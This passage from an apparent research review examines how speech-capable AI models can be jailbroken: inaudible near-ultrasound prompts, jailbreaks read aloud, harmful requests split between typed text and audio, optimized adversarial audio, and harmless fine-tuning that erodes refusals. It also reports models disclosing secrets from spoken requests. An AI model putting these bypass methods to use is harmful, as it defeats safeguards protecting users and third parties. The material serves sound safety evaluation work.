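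The researchers tested a detector based on these clues on 12 hours of recordings, including seven hours of attacks. The tests included attempts to disguise the traces. The detector caught 98% of the attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct, but the researchers could not prove that no attack would get past it. Xia and colleagues argue that a specially crafted signal can evade the earlier software detectors. Their alternative checks whether the speech in a recording matches ultrasound in the same recording, and it made no errors in simulation. But *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the three devices it examined, including an iPhone 14 Pro, filter out the ultrasound before any program can look for it.

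A detector can also learn what normal speech looks like and flag anything else, so it doesn't need examples of every attack. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Normality is Enough*, tested this approach on 383,320 samples from 24 devices, which is far more convincing than a test on 14 recordings. When they set the detector to miss attacks as often as it wrongly flagged normal speech, both rates averaged 2.23%. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, that would mean a false alarm about every two days. People might accept this if the device asked for confirmation, but probably not if it ignored the command. A liveness check might also help, since these attacks come from a loudspeaker.

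### Ultrasound and end-to-end speech models

Sound passes through the microphone before it reaches any model, so an end-to-end speech model should receive a hidden command just as a speech recognizer does. For the same reason, detectors that examine the raw recording should also work for end-to-end models.

Ling and colleagues tested the attack on two end-to-end speech models, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo. They played spoken jailbreaks as near-ultrasound to an iPhone 14 Pro one meter away and gave the phone's recordings to the models as input. Another AI model graded the replies, with higher scores meaning less refusal and a maximum of 1. GLM-4-Voice scored 0.98 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored 0.58.

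These scores depend both on whether the words arrived intact and on whether the wording got past the models' refusal training. The words do seem to have arrived, since transcripts of the recordings had only about two to four errors per 100 words in tests with background noise, although the prompts were much longer than the commands of 2017. The wording made a large difference. Two older kinds of jailbreak, which a recognizer could also transcribe almost perfectly, scored only 0.16 and 0.52 on Qwen-Omni-Turbo when the researchers sent them by the same route. With Grok-4, a text model that received transcripts, removing one part of the new wording cut the score from 0.78 to 0.18. The experiment therefore shows that long spoken prompts can reach an end-to-end model through a phone's microphone, but not that such models are less likely to refuse a request because it came as ultrasound.

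In a listening test, 32 people tried to distinguish background sound containing a hidden prompt from the same sound without one. They were right 48% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. But the youngest listener was 21, so the test doesn't show whether children would notice the prompts. Children can hear higher pitches than adults, which is why Zhang and colleagues had avoided near-ultrasound.

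Inaudibility matters more to a third party than to a user attempting a jailbreak. Ling and colleagues argue that their method would also work for ordinary commands, like those used in 2017, but they tested only jailbreaks.

No published study appears to have tested ultrasound commands during a live conversation with a current full-duplex product such as GPT-Live. The attacker might not need a wake phrase, since the model is already processing audio. But the user would be listening and might well notice the assistant answering a question they hadn't asked.

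## The same harmful requests in text and in speech: the JALMBench tests

The ultrasound jailbreaks depended heavily on their wording, so they provide little evidence of how a speech model responds to an ordinary harmful request spoken aloud. A simpler experiment is to give a model the same request in text and in speech and compare the replies.

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 speech models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech. An AI judge graded the replies, and the researchers checked its grades against human ratings. Such judges make mistakes, but those that are equally common for text and speech mostly cancel out when the two are compared.

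JALMBench also tested eight attack methods. Four were text jailbreaks converted to speech, and four changed the audio itself. The full collection contains 11,316 texts and 245,355 recordings, an average of 46 written and almost 1,000 recorded versions of each request. The plain requests are a tiny part of the collection, but they are the best test of whether text-trained safeguards carry over to speech, because only the form of the request changes and there is no attempt to defeat the safeguard.

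### One model behind the average

For plain requests, the attack success rate averaged 17.0% in text and 21.5% in speech, or about 42 and 53 unsafe answers per 246 requests. This suggests that safety training carries over to speech with a modest loss.

Individual models can differ widely from this average. The rate for LLaMA-Omni, an open model, rose from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech, or from about 24 requests to 145. The rate for Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 6.9% to 7.3%, a difference of one request. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio gave unsafe answers to about 3% of the spoken requests.

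If both averages give the 12 models equal weight, LLaMA-Omni contributes

(58.9 − 9.6) / 12 ≈ 4.1 points

of the 4.5-point difference between speech and text. Without it, the averages would be about 17.7% in text and 18.1% in speech. The other 11 models did not necessarily all behave like Qwen2-Audio, since some may have become safer in speech and others less safe. But the overall difference comes almost entirely from one model with a severe problem.

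LLaMA-Omni looks safer than the average model on typed requests, but its attack success rate on spoken requests is nearly three times the average. A developer who tested only text would have missed this failure, the worst in the comparison, and one who looked only at the average speech result would have underestimated it.

The direction of the difference also varies. Aloufi and colleagues compared the toxicity of two models' replies to the same prompts in text and in audio. Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio, and Qwen2-Audio to text, though neither difference was large.

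### Do audio tokens carry safety over better?

Peng and colleagues argue that safety training carries over better to models that turn speech into discrete audio tokens than to models that use continuous features. If true, this would be useful to developers, who choose between the two designs early and can't easily switch later. The idea is plausible because audio tokens enter the language model in much the same way as words.

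The evidence that discrete tokens help safety carry over from text to audio is thin. Only three of the 12 models use them, and those three also differ from the others in language model, training data and amount of safety training. Peng and colleagues also credit another feature, training on sequences that alternate between text and audio, with helping safety carry over. When a model has both features, comparing finished models can't separate their effects.

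Qwen2-Audio is a counterexample. It uses continuous features, but gave only one more unsafe answer when the requests were spoken instead of typed. LLaMA-Omni, which also uses continuous features, had an increase of 49 points. The two models are at opposite ends of the range, so something other than the choice between continuous features and tokens must explain most of the difference between them.

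GLM-4-Voice is one of the three models with discrete tokens. The JALMBench paper gives two attack success rates for it on plain spoken requests, 19.5% and 26.4%, which differ by about 17 requests. The lower rate would put it slightly below the average for speech, and the higher one clearly above. At either rate, it gave unsafe answers far more often than Qwen2-Audio did, so the counterexample still holds.

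A model can also look safer than it is because it misinterprets harmful spoken requests. This could favor either design, depending on which models are worst at recognizing speech.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of Qwen2-Audio's low rate. In a later test with human voices, the model gave a harmless reply because it misunderstood the request only about 3% of the time. To settle the question about tokens, researchers would have to train the same language model twice on the same data, once with tokens and once with continuous features, and check that both versions understood speech equally well.

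### An earlier study with much higher rates

A year before JALMBench appeared at a conference, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, reported that open models gave unsafe answers to 69.14% of harmful spoken questions, more than three times the JALMBench average. Differences in how the studies counted unsafe answers, the typed instructions they used and the models they tested explain most of the apparent conflict.

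Yang and colleagues tested four open models and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro on 350 questions about subjects such as fraud, malware and hate speech. They asked each question five times and counted it as answered if an AI judge, Llama Guard 3, rated at least one reply unsafe. On average, the open models answered 69% of the questions by this measure, and 51% of their individual replies were unsafe.

Qwen2-Audio's failures were concentrated on certain questions, and it refused others every time. It gave an unsafe reply in 28% of attempts. If every question had had that same chance on each attempt, about 81% of the questions would have drawn an unsafe reply at least once in five tries, but only 57% did. That share varied from 33% to 81% across the seven subjects, so the choice of questions can change the overall figure considerably.

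The spoken questions came with a typed instruction to answer in detail. Yang and colleagues also typed the questions, with and without a similar instruction, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of speech. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one unsafe reply.

| Model | Typed question alone | Typed question with instruction | Spoken question with typed instruction |
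|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

For the four open models, the average rises from 29.7% to 51.7% when the instruction is added, and then to 69.1% when the question moves into speech. The instruction therefore accounts for more than half of the total increase. The effect of speech is still large, about 17 points, but comparing only the first and last columns would make it seem more than twice as large.

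Yang and colleagues also gave Qwen2-Audio the recordings without any typed text, which is closer to ordinary conversation with a voice assistant. The model gave unsafe answers to 25.4% of the questions, compared with 21.0% when they were typed alone. As a share of all attempts, unsafe answers made up 10.1% for recordings and 6.6% for text. These results are much closer to the 7.3% and 6.9% in JALMBench, though the two studies used different questions and judges.

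The earlier study shows that this apparent robustness is fragile. Adding a typed instruction to the recording raised Qwen2-Audio's rate by question from 25.4% to 56.7%, while a similar instruction raised the rate for typed questions from 21.0% to only 28.5%. Anyone running a service that accepts text and speech in the same message should therefore test the two together, because good results for each alone don't guarantee that the combination is safe.

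The two SALMONN models are weak evidence about whether safety training carries over from text to speech, because both started from versions of Vicuna, a text model whose developers had not trained it for safety. Vicuna-7B gave at least one unsafe reply to 68.2% of the questions when they were typed alone. SALMONN-7B's rate was 32.8%, but Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a large number of irrelevant replies, not to better safety.

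JALMBench found support for this in the first words of the replies. Qwen2-Audio's harmless replies mostly began with an explicit refusal, such as an apology, while its harmful ones mostly began with a list of steps or a restatement of the question. SALMONN-7B's harmless and harmful replies began in much the same way. The model seems to have tried to answer nearly everything and often failed.

The Qwen models are a better test, since the text model behind them had been trained to refuse. When the questions were typed alone, that text model gave an unsafe reply in 2.2% of attempts, compared with 7.5% for Qwen-Audio and 6.6% for Qwen2-Audio. Audio training had apparently weakened refusals even for text. Comparing text and speech within one speech model misses this loss, because it happens before either test. Qwen2-Audio's almost identical rates for text and speech in JALMBench therefore don't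 prove that adding speech left its refusals as strong as before.

### Silence and noise

Part of the difference between text and speech may come from the presence of audio, whether or not it contains spoken words. Yang and colleagues kept the harmful questions as text but attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. Qwen-Audio's attack success rate by question changed by up to 33 percentage points compared with text alone. Random noise affected all four open models, while silence mainly affected the two Qwen models.

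More recent models have the same weakness. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) paired typed requests with silence, background noise or a babble of voices. For Voxtral, an open model, the share of harmful or borderline replies rose by up to 20 percentage points. Most of the other open models they tested also did worse with a recording added.

To check whether the presence of audio weakens refusals, a developer can easily rerun the ordinary text tests with a silent recording attached. If refusals fall, at least some of the problem comes from the presence of audio, whatever it contains. Without this check, the developer could mistake the problem for a failure to recognize harmful speech and respond by collecting more recordings of harmful requests.

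### Audio designed to defeat the model

All of these rates are for plain requests, with no attempt to get past a model's refusals. The strongest attack in JALMBench, which optimized the audio to do so, succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for plain speech. That is an increase of about 75 points, whereas moving from text to speech raised the average rate by 4.5 points.

The rate for plain requests is a reasonable guide to what happens when an ordinary user asks for something dangerous. The rate for optimized audio is closer to what a skilled and persistent attacker could achieve. Many users will never attempt such an attack, but for the most dangerous requests, a few successful attackers may matter more than millions of people who ask once and give up, so a low rate for plain requests is little reassurance. Peng and colleagues also found that existing general-purpose moderation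 improved security only slightly.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreak*, reached a similar conclusion with a separate set of 1,495 adversarial recordings covering ten kinds of forbidden content. None of the leading models they tested was consistently robust. Small changes to the sound that preserved the request's meaning could make a model much less safe.

Gemini-1.5-Pro shows how far the two measures can diverge. In the study by Yang and colleagues, its attack success rate never exceeded 2% for plain questions in any form. They then split each of 50 harmful requests between typed text and speech, so that neither part looked dangerous by itself. At least one of five attempts succeeded for 70.7% of the requests, compared with 27.3% when the whole jailbreak was in text. The jailbreak's wording therefore accounts for some of the failure, but moving a single word into the audio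 made the attack far more effective. A filter that checked only the typed part would have found little to flag.

### What newer models do

Most of the models behind these figures are now old. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen-Audio and its successor, Qwen2-Audio, but Alibaba has since released Qwen3-Omni. Google has released several generations of models since Gemini-1.5-Pro, LLaMA-Omni has a successor, and OpenAI has deprecated GPT-4o-Audio. The older results are still good evidence that a speech model can lose much of its text model's safety, but they don't reliably indicate how often current products fail.

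In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and two Gemini 3 models. They presented plainly harmful requests in English and Chinese as text, as clear speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. They measured how often the models refused, so incoherent replies did not raise a model's score.

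The open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the requests, and their refusal rates differed little between text and speech. But Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in text and 92.1% in clear speech. The researchers had discarded any recording in which a speech recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong, so these results apply to speech that is easy to understand.

Wang and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced refusals more sharply in text than in speech. They suggest that the models are more helpful when they receive text, giving longer and more detailed answers, and more often give a short refusal in speech. This result is compatible with the 96.2% in JALMBench because most of these jailbreaks relied on their wording, while the JALMBench figure came from an attack that altered the audio.

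Safeguards for private information carried over to speech much less well in some models. Wang and colleagues asked the models to repeat, reformat or save secrets such as card numbers and passwords. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. The open models disclosed secrets at similar rates in text and speech, above 60% in both. Whether or not an assistant should refuse to read a user's own card number back to them, Gemini-3-Pro usually refused in text and mostly failed to apply the same rule to speech. A model can therefore keep refusing violent or criminal requests in speech while losing other safeguards.

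The results in *RedVox* are less reassuring. Savoldi and colleagues recorded volunteers reading harmful statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and paired each recording with a short typed question about the statement. The eight models they tested included GPT-realtime-2, two Gemini 3.1 models and Qwen3-Omni. Speech was the most vulnerable form of input overall. Depending on the model, between 10% and 44% of replies to spoken requests were unsafe or borderline.

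Several differences help explain why the two studies of newer models disagree. Phi-4 and Voxtral, which had the highest rates of unsafe replies in *RedVox*, were not in *VoxSafeBench*. About a third of the *RedVox* requests concerned stereotypes. These requests produced many of the borderline replies, and they call for a refusal less clearly than a request for an illegal weapon does. The typed question may also matter, since a typed instruction alongside speech had a large effect on Qwen2-Audio in the earlier study. Language also made a difference, with 5.1% of replies unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages across all forms of input.

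Savoldi and colleagues did not test requests delivered entirely in speech, because they expected the models to misunderstand more often. This was sensible for measuring refusals, but it means their results apply less directly to hands-free conversation. They used real voices, which is a clear advantage over the synthetic speech in JALMBench.

The commercial models and Qwen3-Omni did best, giving unsafe replies to no more than 3.4% of requests across text, silence, noise and speech. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate, about 1%. But in another 9.9% of cases, its reply was harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Savoldi and colleagues count these cases separately from real refusals.

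## Why safety training carries over from text to speech, and when it does not

Most recent speech models refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, though LLaMA-Omni did far worse in speech in the JALMBench tests. How well refusals carry over depends on how similarly a model internally processes the spoken and written versions of a sentence, and on how much the audio training changes the text model itself.

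### A limit on the difference between speech and text

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The numbers at a given layer are the model's representation of the input. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues compare the representations that a set of sentences produces in speech and in text. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *P*ₐ(*z*) is how likely speech is to produce a representation *z*, and *P*ₜ(*z*) is how likely text is to produce it, the divergence is

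*d* = average of log (*P*ₐ(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)) over the spoken sentences

When speech and text produce the same distribution of representations, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and *d* is 0. The divergence grows as speech more often produces representations that text rarely produces.

Now take any behavior, such as refusing or giving an unsafe answer, and let *p*ₐ and *p*ₜ be its probability for speech and for text. Then

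|*p*ₐ − *p*ₜ| ≤ √(*d*/2)

The proof relies on the later layers working the same way whether a representation came from speech or text. Each representation therefore leads to the behavior with a fixed probability. *p*ₐ and *p*ₜ are the averages of that probability over the distributions of speech and text representations, so they can't differ by more than the distributions do. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the distributions to √(*d*/2).

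If the divergence *d* is 0.02, the probabilities differ by at most √0.01 = 0.10. If *d* is 0.5, they can differ by up to √0.25 = 0.50. The bound is useless when *d* is 2 or more, because it is then at least 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A cascade with a perfect transcript has a divergence of 0, because its text model receives the same input whether the user types or speaks.

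Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of typed harmful requests. If *d* is 0.02, it gives unsafe answers to at most 13% of the same requests when they are spoken, so most of its refusals must carry over. The same limit applies to jailbreaks, so one that works 85% of the time when typed must work at least 75% of the time when spoken. Bringing speech closer to text therefore carries over the text model's weaknesses along with its refusals. This is the "curse" in the paper's title, where "alignment" means the match between speech and text.

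The bound also implies that a large difference in behavior requires a large divergence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro's rate of disclosing secrets was 53.8 percentage points higher in clear speech than in text, so the divergence *d* for these requests must be at least 2 × 0.538², or about 0.58. Outsiders can't measure it directly because Google keeps the model's internals private.

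The guarantee has two practical limits. It applies to averages over a set of requests, so a model with a small *d* could still answer a few spoken requests that it would refuse in text. It also covers only speech that the model represents much like text. An attacker can break that match by altering the sound, as the perturbations that hijack a model do, and the guarantee does not cover such audio even if *d* is small on ordinary speech.

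### Typed jailbreaks read aloud

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, the open model InteractiveOmni, and GPT-4o-Audio. For 100 harmful requests, they tried written jailbreaks made by three published methods, the same jailbreaks in synthetic speech, and five attacks designed for audio. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1.

Without a jailbreak, the requests averaged 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. The written jailbreaks averaged 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the method, and their spoken versions averaged 0.45 to 0.72. The audio attacks ranged from 0.04 to 0.62. On a second set of 100 requests, the best audio attack came closer to the best spoken jailbreak, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.71.

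Chen and colleagues conclude that the risk in audio comes largely from weaknesses to text attacks. This is a fair reading for attackers who can't see inside the model, but the study left out white-box attacks that optimize the sound, and optimized audio was the strongest attack in JALMBench. The comparison was also uneven, because one of the audio attacks was limited to three fixed attempts per request, while the written jailbreaks could be revised over many rounds.

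Offering no typed input would probably do little to block spoken jailbreaks, because attackers can refine them on another model. Jailbreaks developed on Qwen3-Omni and then spoken to the other four models still averaged between 0.48 and 0.71, depending on the method. Three audio attacks that need no typed input averaged between 0.04 and 0.43 on those four models.

For two of the models, the researchers published estimates of *d* for each jailbreak method. The table lists these beside the scores. The limit applies to average scores as well as probabilities, because the scores also lie between 0 and 1.

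| Model | What the jailbreak relies on | Estimated *d* | Largest possible difference | Typed score | Spoken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Automated search for strategies | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Written formatting | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | Persuasion | 2.93 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
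| InteractiveOmni | Automated search for strategies | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni | Written formatting | 3.28 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Both differences that the bound restricts are well within it. Jailbreaks that rely on formatting lose symbols and line breaks when a synthesizer reads them aloud, so the model no longer receives quite the same request. InteractiveOmni seems to represent speech and text differently regardless of the jailbreak, and jailbreaks were less than half as effective on it when spoken. The model was still unsafe, since three of the five audio attacks scored above 0.6. Its ordinary refusals did carry over to speech, with plain requests scoring 0.07 in text and 0.09 in speech. Refusals carry over when the divergence is small, but evidently they can also carry over when it is not.

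These values of *d* are probably underestimates. The researchers compressed each representation to 15 numbers and trained a classifier to tell speech from text. Compression can reduce the divergence between two distributions but can't increase it, so the true divergence may be larger and the real limit looser than 0.10.

They also varied the synthetic voice, its speed and the software that produced it, and compared each estimate of the divergence *d* with the share of the typed jailbreak's score that remained when it was spoken. The correlations were around −0.95, so jailbreaks with a smaller divergence kept more of their effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because versions of one jailbreak in different voices mostly had similar values, and the correlations therefore largely reflect differences among three methods or four models.

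The same logic should apply to safeguards that read a model's representations. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect harmful requests using only text representations, then tested them on speech. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. On speech, the simpler kind of classifier's score fell from 0.79 to 0.77 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but from 0.80 to 0.62 for InteractiveOmni. For Qwen3-Omni, the most capable open model in the test, it fell from 0.78 to 0.70. A developer could reuse a text-trained classifier, but would need to measure its accuracy on speech first.

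### Tracing a refusal inside the model

Similar behavior in speech and text could still come from separate mechanisms. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that refusals of spoken requests depend on. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and converted them all to synthetic speech. They calculated the average difference between the two groups' representations at various points inside five open models. They then removed the component of the representations along that difference and measured how far each model moved away from refusing.

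A refusal usually starts with something like "I'm sorry" and a helpful answer with something like "Sure", so the measure is the logarithm of the odds that the reply's first token begins a refusal rather than a helpful answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it averaged 6.85 on harmful requests, or odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favor of refusing. Removing the component from one of the language model's middle layers lowered it by 7.10, which left the odds about even. Removing the corresponding component at the projector, where sound enters the language model, lowered it by only 0.013.

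Foo and Lee provide the most direct evidence that the refusals come from text training. They calculated the component from typed requests instead of spoken ones, removed it while the model processed speech, and still got 99% of the effect. In the other four models, the largest effects were also in the middle or late layers of the language model.

Some of the 7.10 effect probably reflects phrasing, because the harmless requests came from a set of templates. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank to 1.79, still well above the 0.03 at an early layer. The projector result rules out only a simple refusal signal at that point, and the test could miss a more complicated one. The first token also doesn't determine the rest of the reply. Removing the component turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's.

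Foo and Lee dropped LLaMA-Omni from their study because it refused almost nothing. Their method locates existing refusals, so it can't explain why a model fails to refuse.

### When a speech model behaves like a cascade

If an end-to-end model works out the words and then reasons about them as text, it is close to a cascade in practice. Billa (2026) tested this in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* by comparing speech models with cascades answer by answer. Two systems can disagree simply because their language models differ, so Billa paired Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, with the same language model that each open speech model was built on. For instance, Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade of Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B.

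The tests involved sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a review was positive, and answering common-sense questions. None was a safety test. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck. If *p* is the share of answers on which two systems agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With four equally common topics, chance agreement (*c*) is 0.25, so two systems that agree on 95% of stories have a kappa of about 0.93. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on reviews. For comparison, two cascades with the same language model but speech recognizers of different quality had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98.

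The mistakes are stronger evidence of similarity between Ultravox and its cascade than their overall agreement. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against about 33% by chance. In 81% of those cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model, not speech recognition.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own matched cascade, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85. On reviews, matching the language model lowered agreement from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa examined both models by converting their internal numbers into the nearest words. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of these words appeared in the true transcript, and some formed recognizable phrases. Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%, in fragments of several languages. Ultravox seems to gradually build something like a transcript, while Qwen2-Audio receives text-like information from its encoder at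 the start and then processes it in a way less like reading.

A matched comparison assumes that the language model inside the speech model still behaves like the original, but audio training had apparently weakened Qwen2-Audio's refusals even for typed questions. Such changes could explain part of the disagreement with the cascade, rather than any special way of processing sound.

Billa also erased the parts of the representations that predict text, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Erasing a random part of the same size lowered accuracy far less. This shows that the models need whatever Billa removed, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on a transcript. A model that had lost only the words should still guess the right topic about a quarter of the time, so a score near zero suggests that it could no longer give a usable answer.

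The agreement on clean recordings did not hold when Billa added a babble of voices as loud as the speaker. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on reviews and common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of that cascade on reviews to 5.6 points behind. The likely reason is that Whisper was trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings, so a cascade with a weaker recognizer might not have the same advantage.

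The results suggest that a text filter reading a transcript will usually judge much the same words that a model like Ultravox acts on. The transcript is a less reliable guide to how the model interpreted the sound when the model is Qwen2-Audio or the room is noisy. Nobody has confirmed this with harmful requests in a matched comparison like Billa's.

### Risks that only the sound reveals

Safety training on text teaches a model which words require caution. Text doesn't include the speaker's voice, so a model that treats speech as text hasn't learned from this training how to handle a request that is harmless from an adult but risky from a small child. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions such as how to use a power drill, spoken in a child's voice. They told the models in advance that the right answer might depend on the speaker or the surroundings.

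GPT-4o-Audio answered every one of these questions as if the child speaking were an adult. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the speech models, took the child into account 49.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues also gave the questions to text models with a written note that the speaker was a child, and the best text model took this into account 92.5% of the time. The strongest speech models can usually identify a child's voice when asked directly, so the failure is mostly that they don't use this information when they answer.

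The same gap between recognizing a risk and acting on it appeared in requests involving secrets, even though the risk there is in the words. Gemini-3-Flash correctly identified 98.0% of clearly spoken English requests involving credentials as sensitive, but disclosed the secret in 88.8% of them. A developer who tests only whether a model recognizes a dangerous request could badly overestimate how often it will refuse.

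### Losing refusals through harmless training

The divergence bound limits the difference between speech and text, but it doesn't keep either safe. *d* can stay small even if later training weakens a model's refusals in both. Such training is common because companies fine-tune open models, training them further on examples from their own field.

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three open speech models on harmless recordings and then played them 520 harmful requests. The main training set contained about 6,000 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. They used subsets of it, chosen at random or by how close each question was to harmful requests in meaning or sound. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on a quarter of the questions.

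| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Farthest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 3.27% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 20.19% | 3.27% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.42% | 5.19% |

Kimi-Audio initially refused nearly all harmful requests, but it answered nearly all of them after training on data that contained no harmful examples. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the training examples' similarity to harmful requests in sound mattered more than their similarity in meaning, and the model answered 37.69% of harmful requests in the worst case. A person checking the data would be unlikely to spot the problem, because the examples that sound closest to harmful requests can be innocuous. By one measure based on sound, a question about when scientists developed the polio vaccine was among the closest to a harmful request.

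The 87% figure is an extreme result that depends heavily on the test set and the training recordings. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, the rate for the same version of Kimi-Audio rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%. When the researchers added café noise to the training recordings, the rate on the first set was 0.96%. Results were also erratic with randomly selected training questions. Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.38% after training on a quarter of the questions, 2.88% after half and 32.69% after three-quarters. The general finding that harmless training can weaken refusals is much better supported than any single number, because it rests on three models and several datasets. However, all the harmful requests came from one speech synthesizer, so closeness in sound may partly mean closeness to that synthetic voice.

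Training on recordings had different effects from training on their transcripts. With the quarter closest in meaning, transcripts lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate from 7.69% to 2.12%, while recordings raised it to 20.19%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts did more harm than recordings, at 16.35% compared with 9.42%. A company that fine-tunes a speech model therefore can't assume that results from text training will hold for audio.

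Roh and colleagues kept the audio encoders fixed, so the damage had to be in the language model. They found that an internal signal associated with refusal, which normally rises sharply in the late layers, had largely collapsed. They conclude that the models still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them. This measurement is unreliable for Qwen2.5-Omni because they defined the signal by comparing refused requests with answered ones, and the original model had answered only one request.

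Better evidence that the models can still recognize harmful requests comes from one of their remedies, a written instruction to refuse such requests. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 65.58% to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The models could hardly have followed the instruction so well if they no longer recognized harmful requests. In the second set, between 0.43% and 5.92% of requests still drew harmful answers.

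The instruction is easy to add, but Roh and colleagues tested it only on plain requests, without jailbreaks, and not on the version of Kimi-Audio that had reached 87%. They also did not report whether it made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

Their other remedy is to fine-tune on the harmless examples farthest from harmful ones. Choosing these by meaning left Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 slightly safer than before on the first set of requests (last column of the table). It didn't work for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate rose however much of the distant data the researchers used. (The paper gives that model identical figures for the random quarter and the farthest quarter on both sets of requests, so one pair may be a copying error.) The remedy also requires discarding training examples, possibly the ones a company most needs.

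Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the damage to refusals. On a reasoning test, fine-tuning lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy by 5.3 points and Audio Flamingo 3's by 4.0, and raised Qwen2.5-Omni's by 0.7. A company could see those results, decide the training had gone well and release a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests. Repeating the spoken refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning would catch this, and would take little time with a few hundred recorded requests.

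## Changing the voice and manner of a request

Most of the refusal tests described so far used one calm synthetic voice. Real users have different accents, ages and moods, and anyone with a speech synthesizer can imitate another speaker. If a model responded only to the words, these differences would not change whether it refused. Published estimates of the voice's effect range from almost none to a sixfold rise in unsafe answers, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

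### One voice at a time

In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues repeated their plain harmful requests in other voices. With the default voice, which was gender-neutral with an American accent, the 12 models gave unsafe answers to 22.1% of the requests on average. This figure is slightly above the 21.5% given earlier because it uses the higher of the two rates published for GLM-4-Voice. The average was also 22.1% with a British accent, 23.8% with an Australian one and 24.5% with an Indian one. The averages for male and female voices differed by 0.1 percentage points, and changing the speech synthesizer changed the average by less than one point.

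Six volunteers, a man and a woman from each of three backgrounds (Chinese, Indian and white American), also recorded every request. Their average was 21.5%, which suggests that synthetic speech is a fair substitute for human speech in such tests. But the researchers published only this average, so readers can't tell whether results differed between speakers.

They conclude that the voice has little effect, which is true of the average but not of every model. With the British accent, the rate for Spirit LM, an open model, rose from 27.2% to 39.8%, while SALMONN's fell from 38.6% to 19.1%. These changes mostly canceled out, so the average stayed at 22.1%. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 7.3% to 15.4% with either a male or a female voice. GPT-4o-Audio stayed between 3.2% and 4.1% throughout.

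SALMONN's fall may have little to do with refusal, since the model answered only 2.6% of spoken multiple-choice questions correctly in a separate test that used the default voice.

### Twenty versions of each request

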